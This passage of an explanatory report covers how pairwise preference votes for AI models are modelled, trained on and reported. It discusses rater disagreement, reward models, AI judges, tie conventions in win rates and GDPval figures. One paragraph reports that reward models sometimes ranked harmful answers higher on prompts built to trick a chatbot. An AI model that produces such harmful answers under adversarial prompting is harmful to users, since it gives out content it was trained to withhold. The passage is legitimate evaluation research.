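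In a pairwise comparison, a rater's severity cancels out, so the adjustments are what matter for a split preference. For rater j, a suitable model is

log odds of picking A = c × (rA − rB + t) + b

Here c is the rater's consistency, t is how much more this rater likes A than the average person does, and b is a bias towards the output shown in A's position. A rater with a c near zero is choosing almost at random. If some raters have large positive values of t and others have large negative ones, the panel is divided.

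*Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) also separates personal taste from position bias, and uses both to help explain cycles in pooled votes. These cycles can arise when raters judge by different criteria, even if each rater is consistent.

Estimating these terms takes more than one vote per rater, but the rater doesn't have to judge the same pair more than once. Suppose a rater judges fifty different pairs and picks the shorter answer in forty of them. The analyst can let t depend on the difference in length and estimate that rater's preference for brevity from all fifty votes. This works only for features the analyst has measured.

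### Reward models and AI judges on contested pairs

Ordinary reward models have no rater terms. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured how far apart it placed the two responses in each pair. They also gave pairs from both datasets to an AI judge that could declare a tie:

| Raters' votes | Average reward margin, HelpSteer2 | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
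|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly ties | 0.86 | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 1.22 | 73.8% | 57.3% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about contested pairs as about agreed ones. When people disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge favoured compliance in 68 percent of cases and refusal in 18 percent. A model would therefore lose points if its developer had chosen to have it refuse more requests.

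Zhang and colleagues suggest that an ideal judge would label contested pairs as ties. That would avoid penalizing either policy, but would also give a pair that divides people the same label as a pair where neither response is preferred.

A reward model can instead represent disagreement directly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave the grants out. Most users then have slightly less to read, but low-income students miss information they badly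 need. The votes record which answer each person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the answer with the highest average benefit from such comparisons.

Their alternative gives each output a distribution of rewards with a mean μ and a standard deviation s. If raters prefer A, the loss is

−log Φ((μA − μB) / √(sA² + sB²))

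This method was tested on Anthropic data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, with no labels to show the reward model which was which. The measure r² is the share of the variation in reward that the text itself accounts for. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected the conflict.

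On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 percent of the time. Another version of the method, which used the low end of each answer's distribution as its score, did so 13.4 percent of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model.

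You can't tell from a wide distribution what caused it, though, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also count random error by raters as hidden context. The loss depends only on the ratio of the gap to the combined spread. If A wins 60 percent of votes, a gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 fits as well as a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. The model has to infer the spread from other comparisons and from the assumed shape of the curve.

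Graded answers help distinguish indifference from a divided panel. Zhang and colleagues fixed the scale by treating a reward difference below 0.5 as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. Strong votes on both sides then imply a wide spread of reward differences, while a mixture of ties and slight preferences implies a narrow one. They measured how often a model ranked a contested pair as more divisive than an agreed one, where guessing would be right half the time. Their model was right 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 58 percent on HelpSteer2, while ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing. The new model predicted preferences at least as accurately as the ordinary ones, but it is still a weak detector of disagreement.

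Tests on contested items can also make an AI judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined judges that score programming work, including summaries of code that three people had each rated. On summaries where all three people gave different ratings for content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating was 0.41 to 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement among the people was close to zero, so the judge seemed to do better than they did.

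He and colleagues then treated one of the human raters as the judge and called a summary contested if the other two disagreed. This person also appeared to beat the others, by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. The apparent advantage therefore came largely from how the items were chosen. Raters whose disagreement makes an item contested are bound to agree poorly on it, which puts them at a disadvantage to anyone else. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges. A developer can avoid this selection effect by using one group of raters to find contested pairs and another to score the judge on them.

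### What to train on after a 3:2 vote

Suppose five raters judge a pair and vote 3:2 for A. The developer can train on the majority label, on the vote share as a soft label, on a distribution of rewards, or on separate data for different groups of users. Whether this does any harm depends on why the raters disagreed:

| Training target | If noise caused the split | If values caused the split |
|---|---|---|
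| Majority label: A wins | Often right, but overconfident | Removes the view of two people in five |
| Vote share: A wins 60 percent | Keeps the uncertainty | Records the split, but the trained model still mostly writes A |
| Distribution: small lead, wide spread | May mark a merely difficult pair as divisive | Warns the developer of a divisive pair |
| Separate models: A for one group, B for the other | Invents groups that don't exist | Serves both groups, if the developer knows who is asking |

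*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues against using the majority label. When a prompt has several valid interpretations, the rule for combining votes determines which ones the reward model can still learn. The paper cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social groups. It adds that even a method designed for diverse preferences can fail if it ends by choosing a single answer.

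That last objection applies to soft labels. If 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's reward margin is only 0.41, but with the penalty strength β at 0.1, ideal training multiplies A's probability relative to B's by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the starting model wrote both answers equally often, the trained model would write B less than 2 percent of the time, although 40 percent of raters preferred it. Training would preserve the 60 to 40 split only if β were 1.

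Developers could also make the opposite mistake and infer values that raters don't hold. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on the context, to no preference at all. If the two of five raters who chose B clicked at random, a separate model for people who like B would be fitted to noise.

There is little evidence that training a reward model on majority labels rather than individual votes affects how accurately it predicts raters' choices, though predicting those choices well is a different goal from serving people who disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models both ways. The model trained on majority labels predicted raters' choices 66.3 percent of the time on MultiPref and 68.3 percent on HelpSteer2, compared with 64.8 and 67.8 percent for the model trained on every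 vote. With 500 test pairs per dataset, these differences are too small to matter. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares majority labels, soft labels and reward distributions on four datasets with several annotations per pair, which is a better basis for choosing than a single dataset.

If a question has a right answer, checking the answer is better than using any of the four targets. For matters of taste, the vote share is a reasonable default because it's roughly right under noise and doesn't erase a minority from the data. A distribution is worth the extra work if the developer will act on the warning, for instance by having the model ask a clarifying question. Using separate models requires much stronger evidence, including raters who take the same side on many pairs.

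A single 3:2 vote can't show whether raters are nearly indifferent or divided. If every rater has a 60 percent chance of picking A, five raters will vote 3:2 for A about 35 percent of the time. The figure is the same if 60 percent of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Collecting thousands of such pairs doesn't help if each rater votes only once and nothing else is recorded about them.

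A modest number of repeat judgments would help distinguish indifference from stable disagreement. The developer could have 100 raters each rejudge one contested pair a week later, with the order reversed and no tie option. If they were all choosing at random, about 50 would repeat their choice, give or take 10. If 80 did, most of the disagreement would be stable. Some of that stable disagreement could still be error, because a rater who overlooked the wrong date in a lease summary will probably overlook it again. Someone therefore has to read the contested pairs and check the facts before the developer concludes that users want different things.

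## Reporting a win

Once the votes are in, the developer in the running example will want a single number for the announcement. From 84 wins, 60 ties and 56 losses, the developer can correctly calculate A's win rate as 42, 57, 60 or 72 percent, depending on how they treat the ties.

### One result, several win rates

Let W, T and L be a model's wins, ties and losses, and n the total number of comparisons.

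| Convention | Formula | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright wins | W / n | 42% | 28% | How often did raters prefer this model's output? |
| Ties halved | (W + T/2) / n | 57% | 43% | How often would it win if a coin toss settled each tie? |
| Ties dropped | W / (W + L) | 60% | 40% | When raters named a winner, how often was it this model? |
| Wins or ties | (W + T) / n | 72% | 58% | How often did raters not prefer the other model? |
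| Net advantage | (W − L) / n | +14 points | −14 points | How many more comparisons in 100 did it win than lose? |

Both models have a majority when ties are counted as "wins or ties." Their two scores always add up to 100 percent plus the tie rate, so with 30 percent ties, two equally good models would each score 65 percent. A's 72 percent is therefore 7 points above an even result, not 22. For outright wins, an even result would be 35 percent.

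A reader who has only a "wins or ties" figure S can still roughly check whether the model is ahead. It is ahead only if the tie rate is below 2S − 100 percent, which is 44 percent for A. If S is below 50 percent, the model is behind whatever the tie rate.

The measure does suit some decisions. A company that wants to replace an expensive model with a cheap one may only need the cheap one to be no worse. But ties support the switch only if they mean that the outputs were about equally good, not that the rater found both useless or couldn't judge them.

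Splitting ties evenly between the two sides puts an even result at 50 percent and adds half of A's 14-point net advantage, which gives A 57 percent.

Some laboratories publish "good/same/bad" counts, which are wins, ties and losses under other names. This is the most useful format, because readers can work out any of the figures above from it. A summary ratio is less useful, because it depends on how "same" answers are counted. In the running example, good divided by bad is 1.5, but adding the "same" answers to both counts gives 144/116, or 1.24.

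### An interval for the lead

The net advantage has the standard error

√[(W + L)/n − ((W − L)/n)²] / √n

In the running example, the standard error is √(0.70 − 0.0196) / √200, or 5.8 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of A's lead gives a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 25 points, so the lead could be large or negligible. If each tie counts as half a win, the same data give A a win rate of 57 percent, with an interval of 51 to 63.

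Reporting an interval doesn't fix a badly chosen measure. The interval for "wins or ties" is 66 to 78 percent for A and 51 to 65 percent for B. Both lie entirely above 50 percent, so a careless analyst could conclude that each model is significantly better than the other.

The interval of 3 to 25 assumes 200 independent judgments. If a few raters made them all, the analyst should calculate each rater's lead for A, then divide the standard deviation of those leads by the square root of the number of raters to get the standard error. The standard error's multiplier also has to be larger than 1.96, because a small panel gives a poor estimate of how much raters differ. It is 2.26 for ten raters and 3.18 for four.

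The table shows typical intervals if one rater's votes have a correlation of 0.05, the figure used earlier for planning a panel:

| Raters | Judgments each | Interval if the correlation is known | Interval if estimated from the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 to 28 points | −1 to 29 points |
| 10 | 20 | −2 to 30 points | −4 to 32 points |
| 4 | 50 | −7 to 35 points | −20 to 48 points |

With four raters, the result says almost nothing about what other people would prefer, although the announcement could still truthfully mention 200 comparisons.

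Another way to convey uncertainty is to count how many votes would have to change. Even with 200 independent raters, the interval would include zero if three of them had picked B instead of A. Putting B ahead would take 15 such switches, or 7.5 percent of the votes. Removing a carefully chosen 0.003 percent of the votes was enough to change which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena.

### GDPval and its "wins or ties"

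*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's test of AI models on knowledge work from 44 occupations. An expert in the occupation sees a task and two unlabelled pieces of work, such as spreadsheets or slide decks, and judges which is better. One piece is from a model and the other is from a human professional. A comparison took over an hour on average. In the original study, each model produced three outputs for each of 220 tasks and three experts graded each output, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

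Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with wins or ties in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues accurately describe this as outperforming or matching the human experts in just under half the tasks. The experts won outright in the other 52.4 percent. If the model and the experts had won equally often, the model's combined share of wins and ties would have been 50 percent plus half the tie rate, so the model was more than 2.4 percentage points short of an even result.

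OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) led with a figure of 70.9 percent wins or ties. An appendix gives two more versions of the result, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties, reported | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins, reported | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| "No ties", reported | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
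| Ties halved | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |
| Ties dropped | 36.7% | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| Net advantage | −25.7 points | +20.7 points | +34.1 points |

GPT-5.2 Thinking won outright in slightly less than half of the comparisons, so the professionals won or tied in 50.2 percent. OpenAI's conclusion that the model performs at or above expert level on these tasks still holds, because the model's net advantage is large. Assuming it had as many comparisons as the earlier models, the margin of error on that advantage is about 4 points if the judgments are independent, and about 11 points if the nine judgments on each task provide only as much information as one.

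The improvement over GPT-5 is harder to interpret, because the headline figure rose by 32 points but only 14 of those were clear wins. The other 18 were extra ties. Ties normally become more common as two competitors get closer, but that doesn't explain the increase, since GPT-5 was about as far below an even result as GPT-5.2 Thinking was above it. In a Rao–Kupper model with the threshold that fits GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 would have had about 21 percent ties rather than 3, and a headline figure of about 48 percent. Perhaps the graders or their instructions had changed, or GPT-5's outputs differed from the professionals' in more obvious ways. The 24-point rise in the "no ties" row is probably a fairer measure of progress.

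OpenAI doesn't explain how it removed the ties for that row. The figures match what a threshold model predicts for a forced choice. Rao–Kupper gives 37.1, 60.9 and 67.4 percent for the three models, all within 0.2 points of the reported figures. Dropping the ties doesn't give these figures, and counting each as half a win gives slightly different ones. Davidson's model predicts the same figures as the "ties dropped" row, so if the experts had to name a winner after all, the match favours the threshold models, though figures for three models are too few to settle the matter.

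The 2026 announcements don't separate wins from ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports 83.0 percent wins or ties, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9 percent. GPT-5.5 must be ahead of the professionals unless ties reached 69.8 percent, which is very unlikely, but the size of its lead depends on how many ties there were. Without any ties, its net advantage would be about 70 points. With GPT-5.2 Thinking's 21.1 percent ties, it would be about 49 points, with 64 percent clear wins.

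Small differences between these figures can't support a ranking. GPT-5.5 is 1.9 points above GPT-5.4, but the margin of error for the difference would be about 2.3 points even with 1,980 independent comparisons for each model. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3 percent, which appears to put it behind GPT-5.5, but it would have the larger net advantage if its tie rate were more than 5.2 points lower than GPT-5.5's. The tie rates of the two GPT-5.2 versions differed by 7 points.

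Sites also use different conventions. According to Epoch AI, the public GDPval leaderboard reports both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate, and Epoch's own chart shows the win rate by default. Someone who compares that chart with an OpenAI announcement may think the two disagree. The result tables in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, from September 2026, do not include GDPval.

The GPT-5.4 announcement also reports that human raters preferred its presentations to GPT-5.2's 68.0 percent of the time, but the figure appears without the number of raters or the rule for counting ties. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, GPT-5.4's net advantage across all comparisons would be 56 points if the 68 percent was calculated with ties in the total, but only 29 points if OpenAI dropped them first.

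### When a flipped verdict counts as a tie

Researchers who use AI judges often show the judge each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict flips. Zheng and colleagues described this in 2023 as a conservative approach. It stops a model from winning just because of where its answer appeared, but it also records ties that the judge never declared.

Suppose a judge without a tie option compares 200 pairs in both orders. It picks A both times on 84 pairs, B both times on 56, and whichever output comes first on the other 60. Under the rule, these verdicts give the same counts as the running example. If the researcher had shown each pair only once, A would have won 72 percent of the pairs if always shown first, 42 percent if always shown second, and about 57 percent if the order were random.

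All 60 ties here come from a judge that picked a winner every time. A more biased judge would produce more ties, which would raise the "wins or ties" figure for both models. In the tests by Zarei and colleagues described earlier, swapping the order reversed up to 53 percent of verdicts. At that rate, if the remaining verdicts split evenly, each model would "win or tie" in 76.5 percent of comparisons.

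With a tie option, the judge may also pick A in one order and call a tie in the other. An analyst can count that as a win or a tie, and the report has to state which. Averaging the two verdicts instead gives A three quarters of a win. In either design, the report should list flipped verdicts separately from ties the judge declared in both orders. The flips may reflect random variation rather than position, which the researcher can check by running some pairs twice in the same order.

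### When a tie is a win for neither side

*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, November 2026) uses the strictest convention. The paper presents the Creative AI Researcher (CAR), an AI system that proposes research ideas for a second system to carry out, and compares it with six other AI systems on eight machine-learning tasks. The comparisons are between test scores rather than raters' votes, but the arithmetic is the same. A system's win rate is the share of its 48 comparisons in which it has the strictly higher score after rounding to three decimals.

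| System | Wins–ties–losses | Tie counts for neither | Ties halved | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAR | 36–1–11 | 75.0% | 76.0% | 76.6% |
| autoresearch | 28–0–20 | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| OpenEvolve | 28–0–20 | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 27–3–18 | 56.2% | 59.4% | 60.0% |

CAR comes first in every column, so the paper's main result doesn't depend on the tie rule, but second place does. The AI Scientist-v2 is behind two other systems under the strict rule and ahead of both under the other two rules, because of three ties.

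The strict rule also lowers everyone's win rate when tasks are easy. On a second set of tasks, which included a human competitor, CAR's win rate was 64.8 percent. Yu and colleagues had left out one task because its data gave away the answers, and five of the seven entries, including CAR, had perfect scores on it. Including it would have lowered CAR's win rate to 61.7 percent, although nobody beat CAR on that task. If each tie counted as half a win, CAR's win rate would have been about 66 percent with or without the task.

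The margin of a win in this system can also be very small. On one of the eight tasks, CAR averaged 0.024 and the original AI Scientist 0.023, with standard deviations across three runs of 0.020 and 0.033. This counts as a full win, while two systems that both score 0.014 get no credit. A margin based on the variation between runs would be a better cutoff for a tie than the third decimal place.

### How a reported win can mislead

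Some problems inflate a result and others shrink it, so a reader who finds one shouldn't assume that the true figure is lower.

| Problem | Effect on the reported win |
|---|---|
| Unstated tie rule | "Wins or ties" raises both models' figures, and counting only outright wins lowers both. Dropping ties enlarges the leader's share. |
| High tie rate | Raises "wins or ties" for both models and lowers outright wins. |
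| Few raters | Can push the lead either way, and makes the usual interval too narrow. |
| Fixed order | Favours the model in the position that raters like better. |
| Random order with position bias | Pulls the result towards an even split. |
| Selected prompts | Favours the model whose strengths they suit. Easy prompts usually shrink the lead. |
| Recognisable outputs | Favours whichever company the raters already like. |
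| Very large sample | Leaves the size of the lead unchanged but can make a trivial one look important. |

A company that chooses its tie rule or prompts after seeing the results will usually choose in its favour, so these choices are more likely to inflate a published win than to shrink it.

On GDPval, GPT-5's win rate was 36 percent on spreadsheets, 49 percent in a category of miscellaneous formats, and much lower on plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. A company could therefore change its average considerably by changing the mix of files. Part of the gap may come from the work rather than the file format, since Patwardhan and colleagues note that the text tasks also cover different occupations.

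The same study shows how hard it is to hide which model wrote an output. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert with a grudge against a company could have used these clues to rate its model lower. A developer can measure how well the models' identities were hidden by asking some raters afterwards which model they think wrote each output.

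A high agreement rate between AI judges can be misleading too. In the medical study by Liu, Qiu and colleagues described earlier, three models marked whether answers recommended lab tests or a specialist. Two judges agreed on 97.6 percent of answers, but nearly all their marks were "no", and they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.118 across the comparisons between judges. Liu, Qiu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing their agreement. Agreement on pairwise comparisons with many ties also needs to be corrected for chance, because two judges that call nearly everything a tie will agree most of the time.

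A statistically significant preference can be small. Suppose A wins 35.5 percent of 100,000 independent comparisons, B wins 34.5 percent and 30 percent are ties. The interval for A's lead runs from 0.5 to 1.5 points, which excludes zero, but a user who switched from B to A would get a better answer only about 355 times in 1,000 and a worse one about 345 times. Leads at the top of a ranking can be about this small. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* uses Elo ratings to score models on GDPval tasks, and its top two models have 1,866 and 1,857 points. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means an expected win rate of 51.3 percent, counting each tie as half a win.

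### What a report should state

A report should give the three counts, along with enough detail about the raters and prompts to show whom the result describes. The example fills in the details of the running example with invented ones:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Models and prompts | A against B at default settings, on 100 hard and 100 easy prompts from last month's traffic, in about the proportions that users send |
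| Raters | 200 users of the product, who each judged one pair |
| Form and order | "A is better", "Tie" or "B is better", with model names hidden and the order random |
| Wins, ties and losses | 84, 60 and 56 |
| Net advantage | A leads by 14 points, with a 95 percent interval of 3 to 25 |
| Results by group | A leads by 30 points on hard prompts (12 to 48) and trails by 2 on easy ones (−16 to 12 for A's lead) |
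| Control | Another 100 users judged identical pairs and called 30 percent of them ties |
| Rule set in advance | Switch to A if the whole interval is above 5 points |

If several raters judged the same pairs, the report should also say how much they agreed. If an AI was the judge, the report should give its version, its prompt and the number of verdicts that flipped.

For a headline, the developer could write, "Users preferred A in 42 percent of comparisons and B in 28 percent, and called 30 percent ties." This is barely longer than "A wins or ties 72 percent of the time", and B's developer couldn't use the same result to claim a win.

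Under the rule in the last row, the developer shouldn't switch yet, because the interval starts at 3. If the lead stayed at 14 points, about 125 more comparisons would bring the lower end up to 5. The developer should decide how many to collect before starting, because someone who checks after every vote and stops at the first favourable interval will declare a winner too often.
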